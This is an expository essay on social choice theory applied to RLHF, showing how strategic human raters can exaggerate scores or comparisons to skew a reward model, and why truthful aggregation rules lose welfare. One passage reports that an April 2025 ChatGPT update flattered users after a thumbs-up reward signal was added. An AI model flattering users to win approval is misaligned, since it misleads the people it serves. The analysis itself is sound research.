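# Do the welfare limits of truthful score-based voting rules apply to combining strategic human ratings into a reward signal for AI training?

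## Ratings, reward models and the measure of lost welfare

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, mostly language models, on people's judgements of the models' output. People score or compare responses, and a separate model learns to predict their judgements. The language model then learns to produce responses that this second model predicts people will judge favourably. Voting theory deals with a similar problem, in which many people report how much they like several options and a rule turns the reports into one choice. Theorists have known since the 1970s that most such rules sometimes reward a false report, and have since worked out how much a rule must give up to avoid this. Whether their results apply to human ratings of AI responses depends on how closely the two problems match.

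### From ratings to behaviour

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the method into three steps. A developer trains a language model to follow instructions, collects human judgements and fits a reward model to them, and then optimises the language model against the reward model. For InstructGPT, whose training method ChatGPT followed, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model and about 31,000 in the final step. The reward model does the scoring in that final step, so raters' opinions affect the finished system only through the reward model.

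The raters' own task varies. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the one set by the chip maker Nvidia. Raters saw a prompt with two responses and scored each on a five-point scale, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said which response was better and by how much, with no option for a tie. Three to five people judged most pairs. Nvidia's team kept the three preference judgements closest to one another, averaged them, and dropped the pair if those three were too far apart or if their average rounded to zero. Agreement between raters rose from 0.489 to 0.878, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. This filtering is sensible for a developer who wants one clean standard of helpfulness, but it also discards some of the real differences in what people want, which voting theory is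 concerned with.

Scores and comparisons call for different reward models. With scores, the developer fits the reward model by regression, which makes the squared gap between predicted and actual score as small as possible. If several raters score the same response, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of their scores. With comparisons, the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response $y$ a reward $r(y)$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ at

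$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response is preferred 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88%. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change them. Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

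Comparisons are the more common format, according to Lambert, but developers also train reward models on numerical scores, so theorems about such scores are relevant to their work. Wang and colleagues tested regression models, which learn from scores, against Bradley-Terry models, which learn from comparisons, using matched data. The best regression model got 93.0 on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two responses. The best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch got 92.7, and a combination of the two methods reached 94.1.

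In either format the developer normally fits one reward model to everybody. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user, whose tastes best explain the pooled data and may belong to no actual rater. The language model then trains to please this user. Its policy $\pi$, the probability it gives to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, moves toward the solution of

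$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has drifted from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before this step, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily drift is penalized. The solution multiplies each response's old probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. When $\lambda$ is small, nearly all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward.

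In April 2025, an updated version of ChatGPT flattered its users. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the model's training, and it concluded that this signal, combined with other changes, may have contributed to the flattery. Nothing in the company's account suggests that users were trying to steer the model rather than clicking on what they liked.

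Developers now draw the reward signal from both human and AI judgements. One human judgement cost a dollar or more in 2026, by Lambert's estimate, while a judgement from an AI model cost less than a cent. Leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The rest of this section concerns human judgements.

### Putting raters on one scale

To compare training with voting, we can consider one prompt and treat the $m$ responses that the model might give as candidates, which voting theorists call alternatives. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) take this approach in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. A policy is then a lottery over alternatives. This simplifies training a good deal, since a real model answers a vast range of prompts and what it learns on one affects its answers to others. Gölz and colleagues also work prompt by prompt and say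 that they leave out these effects between prompts.

Each of the $n$ raters has a utility for each alternative, a number that expresses how strongly the rater likes it. Raters' strategic behaviour depends on what they have utilities for. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines a rater's utility for the finished policy as the average reward, by that rater's own standards, of the responses the trained model will give. This definition does not cover raters who do not care what the model ends up doing.

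In the standard theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, utilities represent a person's choices between lotteries, and many sets of numbers represent the same choices. If $u$ represents them, so does $2u + 5$. Adding raw utilities across people therefore depends on arbitrary units and gives more weight to people who use larger numbers. *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2018) points out that even an instruction to score from 0 to 1 means little until somebody specifies what 0 and 1 stand for.

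Two conventions are common. On the unit-range scale, which Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen use, each person's worst alternative gets 0 and the best gets 1. On the unit-sum scale, each person's utilities are nonnegative and add up to 1. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects the reasons for such scales. They remove arbitrary units, give everyone an equal say, and block the crudest manipulation, which is to inflate all of one's numbers at once. Another reason, which Aziz calls somewhat self-serving, is that theorists can prove hardly any useful guarantees without a common scale.

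The old objection to adding up utilities is that nobody can compare one person's utility with another's, and Aziz offers a partial answer. If an outcome reaches a fraction $\alpha$ of the highest possible total of normalised utilities, no other outcome can give every person at least $1/\alpha$ times as much utility and somebody more than that, because its total would exceed the maximum. This remains true if any one person's utilities are multiplied by a positive constant, so the guarantee needs no comparison between people. But it does depend on where zero lies. The unit-range scale puts zero at each person's worst alternative, so on that scale the guarantee covers only gains over that alternative.

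Normalising, however, can exaggerate weak preferences. If a rater finds three responses about equally good, with utilities 0.50, 0.52 and 0.51, the unit-range scale stretches these to 0, 1 and 0.5. The rater then counts as much as somebody who finds one response excellent and another appalling. Gölz and colleagues avoid this stretching by requiring only that utilities lie between 0 and 1. Nvidia's raters did not use a unit-range scale either, since they could give both responses a 3. A developer who wants a unit-range scale has to impose it by instructing the raters or rescaling their scores afterwards.

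### Welfare, distortion and honesty

Once utilities share a scale, the social welfare of an alternative $a$ is the sum of all raters' utilities for it:

$$\mathrm{SW}(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(a).$$

The utilitarian optimum is the alternative with the highest total utility. In range voting, everyone scores each alternative and the highest total score wins, so honest scores select the optimum.

Suppose ten raters judge three responses to a question about mixing two household medicines. Response A answers plainly, B gives the same answer with a one-line warning, and C refuses. Six raters prefer A but like B almost as much. The other four think A is the worst response and C is only slightly better.

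| Response | Each of six raters | Each of four raters | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (plain answer) | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| B (answer with warning) | 0.9 | 1 | 9.4 |
| C (refusal) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Range voting picks B, which gives 9.4 units of welfare. Majority rule picks A, which gives only 6, because six of the ten put it first. The ratio is 9.4/6, or about 1.57.

A reward model fitted by regression to these scores would give the three responses their average scores of 0.6, 0.94 and 0.04. If the starting model gave each response the same probability and the developer set $\lambda$ at 0.1, the trained policy would produce B about 97% of the time and A about 3%. So for a single prompt, averaging scores and optimising strongly comes very close to range voting.

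The ratio depends on the scale, so a welfare bound proved on one scale need not hold on another. On the unit-sum scale, the six raters' utilities for A and B become 0.53 and 0.47, and the four raters' utilities for B and C become 0.91 and 0.09. B is still the optimum, with a total utility of 6.48 against 3.16 for A, and majority rule's ratio rises to 2.05.

One set of ballots says little about a rule, which might do well there and terribly elsewhere. Distortion takes the worst case. For a rule $f$, possibly one that uses chance, it is

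$$\mathrm{dist}(f) = \sup_{u} \frac{\max_a \mathrm{SW}(a)}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{SW}(f(u))\big]},$$

where $u$ ranges over all the utilities that people could have. A distortion of 1 is perfect. Some papers, including Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's, use the reciprocal, the approximation ratio, which is the share of the best possible welfare that a rule guarantees. In the example majority rule secures 64%. It can do worse. If barely more than half of the raters put A first and everybody gives B a score near 1, the ratio approaches 2. On the unit-range scale it cannot go beyond 2 when A has a majority of first places, because A's total is then above $n/2$ and no total exceeds $n$.

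Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 to measure the welfare a rule loses by using only rankings, according to *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, a survey by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues. The survey gives an example with two alternatives on the unit-sum scale. Half the people slightly prefer $a$, with utilities of about 1/2 each, and half strongly prefer $b$, with utilities of 0 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. The rankings are tied, so a rule that uses only rankings may pick $a$, which yields a third of the welfare of $b$. Everyone in this example is honest, so the loss comes entirely from missing information. Range voting avoids this loss because it uses the scores, but it is vulnerable to people who misreport them.

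A rule is truthful if honest reporting maximises each person's expected utility whatever the others report. In symbols, for every person $i$ with true utilities $u_i$, every false report $u_i'$ and all possible reports $u_{-i}$ by the others,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(f(u_i, u_{-i}))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(f(u_i', u_{-i}))\big].$$

Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the same inequality to RLHF. In their version, a rater submits comparisons instead of scores, and misreports by answering as someone with a different reward function would.

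The condition allows no exceptions for unlikely ballots or small gains. Range voting fails it because a voter whose favourite is narrowly behind can make that favourite win by scoring the front-runner 0. On the unit-range scale, honesty and welfare conflict only when there are three or more alternatives. With two, every voter scores one alternative 0 and the other 1, so the majority's choice has the higher total, and Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen note that a majority vote is both truthful and optimal.

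Truthfulness alone is easy to achieve. If a rule ignores the scores and picks one of the three responses at random, no rater has a reason to lie. In the ten-rater example, this rule's expected welfare is about 5.27, for a ratio of 1.78, which is worse than majority rule. A good rule would have to use the scores to find B without letting any rater gain by misreporting them. *On the Welfare of Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Bhaskar and Ghosh, 2018) reports strong lower bounds on the distortion of truthful rules, even though such rules may use the scores. Range voting has a distortion of 1 if the scores are honest, so these bounds reflect the welfare a rule must give up to make honesty in each rater's own interest.

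## How exaggeration changes an averaged reward

In the ten-rater example, range voting picks B, the answer with a warning, by 9.4 to 6. The six raters who prefer A, the plain answer, would each gain 0.1 if A won. They already give A the top score, but they can lower B's. Each rater who scores B at 0 instead of 0.9 takes 0.9 off its total. If three of them do this, B still wins by 6.7 to 6. If a fourth does too, B drops to 5.8 and A wins. In total, the six then gain 0.6 and the other four lose 4, so social welfare falls from 9.4 to 6.

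The four cannot counter this, because their honest scores are already 1 for B and 0 for A. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) notes that strategic scoring under range voting helps a voter's favourite except in rare cases like this one, where the honest scores for the favourite and its opponent are already at opposite ends of the scale. In the paper's starker example, 98 of 99 voters rate candidate X one point above candidate Y on a scale from 0 to 100, and the last voter gives X 0 and Y 100. Y wins by two points. If the last voter really feels that strongly, Y may be a reasonable winner, but a voter who mildly prefers Y and wants Y to win would cast the same ballot.

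### Why extreme scores pay in training

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that, given enough data, a reward model fitted by regression learns the raters' average utility, even if the data don't record who gave which score. An exaggerated score therefore shifts the learned reward just as it shifts a range-voting total.

Training differs from an election in that every change in the reward shifts the trained policy a little, while a single ballot matters only if it changes the result. The table uses the same training set-up as before, with equal starting probabilities and $\lambda = 0.1$.

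| Raters who lower B to 0 | Total for A | Total for B | Range-voting winner | How often the trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9.4 | B | 3% |
| 1 | 6 | 8.5 | B | 8% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.7 | B | 33% |
| 4 | 6 | 5.8 | A | 55% |
| 6 | 6 | 4.0 | A | 88% |

A rater who exaggerates alone raises their own expected utility only slightly, from 0.903 to 0.907, but doesn't need to coordinate with anyone.

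How far should a rater go? Take one response $y$ and hold every other score fixed. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the trained model gives $y$, and let $R_i$ be rater $i$'s expected utility when it gives something else. The rater's expected utility is then

$$U_i = \pi(y)\,u_i(y) + \big(1 - \pi(y)\big)\,R_i.$$

A higher score for $y$ raises $\pi(y)$ but doesn't change $R_i$, because the other responses keep their proportions to one another. So $U_i$ rises with the score if $y$ is better for the rater than what would replace it, and falls with the score if $y$ is worse. A middle score is therefore never strictly better than both ends of the scale. For the six raters, the response that would replace B is nearly always A, which makes $R_i$ about 0.996. B is worth only 0.9 to them, so their best score for it is 0.

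This argument assumes that raters can guess what the model would otherwise produce. It also treats each response separately, while a real reward model generalises from one response to similar ones.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested exaggeration on the language model Llama-2 7B in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*. In one of two tasks, one group wanted harmless replies and the other wanted funny ones, and a reward model represented each group. The researchers blended models trained on the two rewards and selected the blend with the highest reported welfare after the usual penalty for drift. A group could exaggerate by inflating its own reward and subtracting part of the other group's. The more a group exaggerated, the better the selected model did on that group's true reward. Because the groups were simulated, the experiment shows that exaggeration works,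 but not whether real raters attempt it.

### Large elections

Elections have no smooth policy, but extreme scores are usually best there too if there are many voters. Nuñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, use a model in which a voter considers how likely each pair of alternatives is to tie for first place. Write $p_{yy'}$ for the likelihood of a tie between $y$ and $y'$, and $z(y)$ for the voter's score for $y$. The expected gain from a ballot is

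$$\sum_{\{y,y'\}} p_{yy'}\,\big(z(y) - z(y')\big)\,\big(u(y) - u(y')\big).$$

In a large electorate one ballot barely affects the tie probabilities, so the voter can treat them as fixed. Each score in the sum is then multiplied by a constant, and the voter should give the maximum score if the constant is positive and the minimum if it is negative. For B on the six raters' ballots the constant is $-0.1\,p_{AB} + 0.9\,p_{BC}$. Lowering B to 0 therefore helps the voter when a tie between A and B is more than nine times as likely as one between B and C. Otherwise the risk that C, the refusal, will win outweighs the chance of getting A.

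Nuñez and Laslier conclude that scoring on any finite scale from 0 upwards has the same equilibrium outcomes in large elections as approval voting, in which voters mark each alternative yes or no. Voters may still use middle scores when they are indifferent, but this doesn't change which alternatives can win.

In a small electorate, a voter can do better by giving a middle grade than by exaggerating. Nuñez and Laslier give an example with seven voters and grades of 0, 1 or 2, in which one voter's only best reply includes a 1. Another voter is acting at random, and the 1 keeps open the possibility of a three-way tie that might elect the first voter's favourite. Giving the 1 yields an expected utility of 1.11, against 1 for either extreme.

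Exaggeration does not always do harm. *Better-than-average uniform random variables and Eulerian numbers* (2024) considers approval voting by someone who knows nothing about the other ballots and so does best by approving every alternative that is better than average. If the ten raters in the example followed this strategy, the six, whose average utility is 0.63, would give both A and B a 1, and the other four would give a 1 only to B. B would win by 10 to 6, a wider margin than under honest scoring. The harm in the example comes from raters who know, or guess, that the contest is between A and B.

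### Exaggerating through features

So far, each rater has scored whole responses. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead describe each response by $d$ numerical features, such as length or formality, and each rater by $d$ weights, one per feature. A rater's reward for a response is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the rater's weight for that feature. The developer estimates every rater's weights and picks the policy with the highest estimated welfare.

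Their first example has two raters and two features. Response $a$ has features $(1/2, 1/2)$ and response $b$ has $(3/4, 0)$. Rater 1 cares only about the first feature, with weights $(1, 0)$, and rater 2 cares only about the second feature, with weights $(0, 1)$.

| | Response $a$ | Response $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| First rater, true reward | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Second rater, true reward | 1/2 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 3/4 |
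| First rater, reward reported with weights $(1,-1)$ | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total after the false report | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Honest reports select $a$. The first rater is indifferent to the second feature, which $a$ has and $b$ doesn't. If this rater claims to dislike that feature, $b$ wins, which raises the rater's utility from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers welfare from 1 to 3/4.

The same lie works against a method that maximises the utility of the worst-off rater. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this with a second rater who weights both features at 1/2. When the raters report honestly, the method again selects $a$, which gives each rater a utility of 1/2, and the false report again switches the choice to $b$.

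Their second example shows how bad the result can get. It works for any number of raters, but this version has eleven raters and three features. Ten raters put a weight of 0.1 on the first feature and nothing on the others. The eleventh puts a weight of 1 on the second feature. No rater puts any weight on the third.

Response $a$ has a first feature of 0.9999 and nothing else. Response $b$ has a second feature of 0.01 and a third of 0.99995. With honest reports $a$ wins easily, with a total of about 1 against 0.01. Now the eleventh rater reports a weight of 1 on the third feature and 0 on the rest. The reported total for $b$ becomes 0.99995, just enough to beat $a$. Welfare drops by a factor of about 100, and all the eleventh rater gets out of it is 0.01. Making that 0.01 smaller makes the factor as large as one likes. (Kleine Buening and colleagues define welfare as an average but add up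 utilities in this proof. The factor is the same either way.)

However, the example depends on unequal scales. The eleventh rater reports a weight ten times as large as each of the other ten raters' weights, so one false report can cancel out all ten honest ones.

### What rescaling prevents

Putting all raters on the unit-range scale stops them from inflating every score at once. It also removes the problem in the eleven-rater example. With only two responses, each rater now gives one a 1 and the other a 0, so $a$ wins by 10 to 1.

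More generally, under range voting on the unit-range scale, one false report that benefits its author can reduce welfare by at most one unit. If the report switches the choice from $y$ to $y'$, the other raters' total for $y$ can exceed their total for $y'$ by at most 1, the largest gap one report can overcome, and the author's gain offsets part of that loss. In the ten-rater example, four false reports lower welfare by 3.4 units.

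Rescaling doesn't stop raters from exaggerating their scores for responses in the middle. A rater who reports 1, 0 and 0 for A, B and C instead of 1, 0.9 and 0 is still using the whole scale, so rescaling changes nothing. In the election with 99 voters, if there are only two candidates, rescaling turns a one-point preference into 100 against 0, and X wins by 98 votes to 1. But if there is a third candidate whom everyone scores at 0, and the 98 voters give X 100 and Y 99, every ballot already uses the whole scale. Rescaling again changes nothing, and the last voter still makes Y win by two points.

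Sun and colleagues prove something similar for a broad class of training methods that maximise total reward minus a penalty for drift. In their model, each group submits a reward function, which the developer requires to have a maximum of 1 or to sum to 1.

If a group is not indifferent between all responses and gives its least-liked response a score above 0, it can gain by lowering that score, whatever the others report. When the maximum is fixed at 1, this is because lowering the score moves probability from the least-liked response to every other response, all of which the group likes better.

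On the unit-range scale, the least-liked response already has a score of 0, so a group can't use this lie. But a second theorem implies that, with the KL penalty, the group can still gain by misreporting unless every response with a score strictly between 0 and 1 happens to be worth exactly as much to it as what it expects from the trained model.

The unit-sum scale doesn't help with the ten raters either. On that scale, a rater who takes points away from B has to put them somewhere else, and A is the obvious place. Four exaggerators are again enough for A to win, by 5.05 to 4.58. Limiting the size of each rater's weights doesn't help either. In the two-rater example, suppose the squares of a rater's weights must add up to 1, as they do for both honest raters. The first rater can report $(0.6, -0.8)$ within this limit, and $b$ still wins by 0.45 to 0.40.

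Rescaling does even less in large elections. The ballots that Nuñez and Laslier's strategic voters cast already contain both the lowest and the highest score, so rescaling leaves them unchanged. Rescaling also does not correct for a group that overstates its size, which benefited groups in Sun and colleagues' experiment too. Replacing the average with a median is a different kind of remedy, since a median does not depend on how far an extreme score lies from the others.

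### Exaggerating without scores

Raters who only compare responses can also misreport how strongly they prefer one. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters answer with some randomness, following the Bradley-Terry formula, so how often a rater chooses a response reveals the strength of the preference. One of the six raters, who values A at 1 and B at 0.9, would choose A over B 52% of the time if answering honestly. This rater can exaggerate by choosing A 73% of the time, as someone who valued B at 0 would. A developer who fits a separate reward model to this rater's answers on enough similar pairs will then estimate a gap of 1 instead of 0.1.

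Each of those answers is true on its own, since the rater does prefer A, but the misreport is in how often the rater chooses A. A careful rater who picks the better response every time therefore looks like someone with an extremely strong preference. Kleine Buening and colleagues do not let raters flip individual answers later, to keep manipulation separate from the correction of noise.

Developers more often pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if all pairs of responses appear equally often and data are unlimited, the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. They note that this gives raters a reason to misreport, since voting theorists have long known that voters can gain by submitting false rankings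 under the Borda count.

In the ten-rater example, suppose that raters compare the responses in pairs and always choose the one they prefer, and that a response gets one point each time a rater chooses it over a rival. A gets 12 points, B gets 14 and C gets 4, so B wins. The six raters who prefer A can't lower B any further relative to A, because they already choose A every time. But they can claim to prefer C to B, and each rater who does so moves a point from B to C. If three of them do this, B falls to 11 points and A wins. When the raters gave scores, three exaggerators were too few to make A win.

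In a Borda count, the gap between two responses in a rater's ranking depends on how many other responses the rater places between them. The six raters widen the gap between A and B by ranking C between them. To do this they have to judge B against C, so a rater who only compares A with B can do no better than answer truthfully.

Raters also have to know how the developer combines their answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes raters as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, and suggests rules that are harder to manipulate than the Borda count. One kind picks the response that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, if there is one. In the ten-rater example that response is A, which beats both B and C by 6 to 4. No rater could gain by lying, because the six already get their favourite and the four already vote against A in both contests.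 But even with honest answers, welfare would be 6, the level to which exaggeration lowered it under range voting.

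## What a truthful rule may do with scores

A head-to-head majority vote gives none of the ten raters a reason to lie, but a truthful rule must meet that standard for every possible set of ballots. Suppose three voters rank the alternatives A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each alternative loses one head-to-head vote by 2 to 1, so the rule needs a fallback to choose the winner. If the fallback picks A, the voter who ranks A last can claim to prefer C to B. C then beats both of the others and wins, which this voter prefers to A. The example is symmetrical, so if the fallback picks B or C, a different voter can gain from the same kind of lie.

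### Why a deterministic rule needs a dictator

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that no fallback can fix this. With three or more alternatives, a truthful rule that doesn't use chance and can elect any of them must be a dictatorship, which always elects the favourite of one fixed voter.

A truthful deterministic rule can respond only to voters' rankings, not to their numerical scores. *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) gives the reason in a footnote. Suppose a rule elects A for one set of a voter's scores and B for another set with the same ranking. A voter with that ranking would always submit the set that elects whichever of the two they prefer, even if the other set is their honest one.

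We can see why one voter ends up deciding by looking at a voter's menu, which is the list of alternatives they could make win by changing their own ballot while the other ballots stay fixed. Under a truthful rule, the voter always gets the alternative they like best on the menu, since otherwise a different ballot would serve them better.

The rule must also elect any alternative that everyone ranks first. If a set of ballots elects C and the voters then move C to the top one at a time, C must keep winning. Otherwise, the last voter to change would do better by submitting their old ballot.

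Now take two voters and three alternatives, and suppose Voter 2 ranks B first, C second and A last. A truthful rule cannot offer Voter 1 a menu of just A and B. If Voter 1 ranks C first and A second, A wins, because C is not on the menu. But if Voter 2 also put C first, C would win. Voter 2 prefers C to A and would therefore gain by misreporting. Similar arguments eliminate every menu but two. Either the menu contains all three alternatives and Voter 1 decides, or it contains only Voter 2's favourite and Voter 2 decides.

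### Letting chance decide

A truthful rule can avoid dictatorship by using chance to pick the winner. In 1977 Gibbard showed that every such rule that uses only rankings is a mixture of truthful one-voter rules, which use one person's ballot, and truthful two-alternative rules, which can elect only one of two fixed alternatives. *Welfare Maximization and Truthfulness in Mechanism Design with Ordinal Preferences* (2013) adds that the weights in the mixture do not depend on the ballots.

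Two examples of such a mixture are electing the favourite of a randomly drawn voter and holding a majority vote between two randomly drawn alternatives. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen mention a less obvious one-voter rule, which elects each of the voter's top two alternatives with probability 1/2. The voter has no reason to lie, because no false ranking can give them anything better than an even chance of their two favourites. They would have a reason to lie if the rule always elected their second choice.

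The theorem depends on how the probabilities change when a voter swaps two neighbours in a ranking, say the third and fourth alternatives. Honesty must be optimal for every set of utilities that fits the ranking, including utilities close to 1 for the top two alternatives and close to 0 for the rest. A voter with those utilities cares almost only about the combined probability of the top two. The swap cannot change that probability, because if the swap raised it, this voter would lie, and if the swap lowered it, a voter with similar utilities whose true ranking was the swapped one would report the original ranking instead. The same reasoning applies to every other cut-off in the ranking except the one between the two neighbours, so only their own probabilities can change. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2007), in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, call this a "local" property.

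Truthfulness severely limits how voters can affect one another. Suppose a voter's swap moves some probability from $y$ to $z$. Another voter's swap can't change the probability of an alternative it leaves out. The amount moved can therefore depend on other ballots only through how they rank $y$ against $z$, which is the information a two-alternative rule uses. Otherwise it depends on the voter's own ranking, as in a one-voter rule.

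Many of these mixtures may fail to elect an alternative that everyone ranks first. Avoiding this means dropping every two-alternative rule, since everyone might favour a third alternative. It also means dropping every one-voter rule that ever elects something other than the chosen voter's favourite, since everyone might have cast the same ballot. Only random dictatorship remains, which picks each voter with a fixed probability and elects the chosen voter's favourite.

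If each of the ten raters were equally likely to be picked, random dictatorship would choose A, the plain answer, 60% of the time and B, the answer with a warning, 40% of the time. Dutta and colleagues describe 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite but all rank the same alternative second. Random dictatorship never elects this compromise, because nobody ranks it first.

### Scores do not rescue the compromise

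In 1980 Aanund Hylland proved, in a paper that was still unpublished decades later, that using scores does not help a truthful rule find such a compromise if the rule must also respect unanimity. This holds even though the local property no longer applies, so a change in one score could in principle shift every probability.

Dutta and colleagues give a simpler proof of a slightly narrower version. They assume that utilities are on the unit-range scale, that there are at least three alternatives, and that every voter has a single favourite. Under these assumptions, a cardinal rule is truthful and certain to elect a unanimous favourite if and only if it is a random dictatorship.

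The main step of the proof needs only two voters and three alternatives. Suppose Voter 1's favourite is A, and Voter 2's favourite is C but Voter 2 values A at just under 1. Voter 2 could guarantee that A wins by naming it as favourite, so an honest ballot must also be worth nearly 1 to Voter 2. That leaves almost no probability for B, which Voter 2 values less. The split between A and C can't depend on the rest of Voter 1's scores, because Voter 1 would submit whichever scores gave A a higher probability. Dutta and colleagues then show that the split is the same for every pair of favourites, with probability $\lambda$ for Voter 1's and $1-\lambda$ for Voter 2's.

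Now let both voters value B at almost 1 while keeping A and C as their favourites. Suppose the rule elects A, B and C with probabilities $p_A$, $q$ and $p_C$. Replace Voter 1 with somebody whose favourite is B, who values A at almost 1 and C at 0. Honesty gives this person about $\lambda$, by the previous step. Submitting the original Voter 1's ballot would give about $p_A + q$, since A and B are both worth about 1. Truthfulness therefore requires $\lambda \ge p_A + q$, and the mirror-image argument for Voter 2 requires $1-\lambda \ge p_C + q$. Adding the two gives

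$$1 \;\ge\; p_A + p_C + 2q \;=\; 1 + q,$$

so $q$ must be 0. A compromise that both voters like almost as much as their favourites never wins. One that they like less can't win either, because under a truthful rule, raising one alternative's score while leaving the others alone never lowers its probability. Dutta and colleagues extend the result to more voters by merging two voters into one and repeating the argument.

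The theorem is slightly weaker when voters can have tied favourites. Each voter still controls a fixed share of the probability, but the rule may split that share among the voter's favourites, and some ways of splitting it are not truthful.

The proof relies on utilities arbitrarily close to 1. Dutta and colleagues therefore also consider voters whose utilities for two alternatives, if they differ at all, differ by at least $\eta$. For two voters and three alternatives, they construct a truthful rule that respects unanimity and can still elect a compromise. If both voters value the compromise at 0.5 or more, it can win with probability up to $\eta/(1+\eta)$. With $\eta = 0.25$, as on a five-point scale, that is 20%. But people's actual utilities must have these gaps, and a five-point rating form doesn't create them. As $\eta$ shrinks towards 0, rules of this kind can only converge to random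 dictatorships.

Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, also finds that near-ties at the top cause the problem. One of Lederer's rules elects any alternative that all but one of the $n$ voters rank first, and otherwise uses random dictatorship. Suppose all but two voters rank C first. One of the two can guarantee that C wins by falsely ranking it first. This moves a probability of $1/n$ to C from the liar's favourite and another $1/n$ from the other voter's favourite. On the unit-range scale, the lie can benefit the liar only if they value C at more than 0.5. The rule is therefore truthful for voters who value their second choice at 0.5 or less, but the six raters who value B at 0.9 are well above that limit.

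### Buying honest scores with bad outcomes

Truthful rules can use the strength of preferences if they give up the guarantee for unanimous favourites. Feige and Tennenholtz (2011), in *Responsive Lotteries*, designed lotteries that give one person a reason to report exact utilities. Their quadratic lottery for three alternatives works on the unit-range scale, with the second choice worth some number $a$ between 0 and 1. The probabilities of winning are

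$$p_{\text{first}} = \frac{4-a^2}{6}, \qquad p_{\text{second}} = \frac{1+2a}{6}, \qquad p_{\text{last}} = \frac{1-2a+a^2}{6}.$$

| Reported utility of second choice | First choice wins | Second choice wins | Last choice wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 33.3% | 4.2% |
| 0.9 | 53.2% | 46.7% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Suppose the true utility is $a$ but the person reports $x$. Their expected utility is

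$$U(x) = \frac{4-x^2}{6} + a\,\frac{1+2x}{6} = \frac{4 + a + 2ax - x^2}{6},$$

and its derivative is

$$U'(x) = \frac{a-x}{3}.$$

The derivative is positive when $x$ is below $a$ and negative when $x$ is above it, so the best report is $a$. A false report leaves the rater worse off by $(a-x)^2/6$, which is small for a slight error and grows quickly with exaggeration. Lying about the ranking doesn't help either, because a higher-ranked alternative never has a lower probability than one ranked below it.

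Under the formula, raising the report slightly from $x$ gives the second choice more probability, with a fraction $x$ of the increase coming from the first choice and $1-x$ from the last. The person is swapping a gamble worth $x$ for an alternative worth $a$, so they gain by raising the report until it reaches $a$. An honest middle score is worthwhile only because the last choice can win. If it never could, the second choice would gain probability only from the first, and everybody would report whatever score gave the second choice the least probability, however much they liked it.

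A rule can extend this lottery to many people by drawing one of them at random and applying the lottery to that person's scores. A rater in the group of six who lowers B from 0.9 to 0 loses 0.135 in expected utility if drawn, and otherwise the change has no effect. Under range voting, the same exaggeration did the rater no harm, and it was beneficial when enough of the six did it. The table uses the ten raters' honest ballots to compare this rule with two that use only rankings.

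| Truthful rule | A (plain answer) | B (answer with warning) | C (refusal) | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote between two random alternatives | 67% | 33% | 0% | 7.13 |
| Random rater's favourite | 60% | 40% | 0% | 7.36 |
| Quadratic lottery for a random rater | 37% | 55% | 8% | 7.40 |

The quadratic lottery makes B the most likely winner even though six of the ten raters put A first, so it responds to how much the raters like B. But it chooses C, the refusal, 8% of the time, which cancels nearly all the gain. If all ten raters wanted A and valued their second choice at 0.5, the lottery would choose A only 62.5% of the time, while random dictatorship would always choose A.

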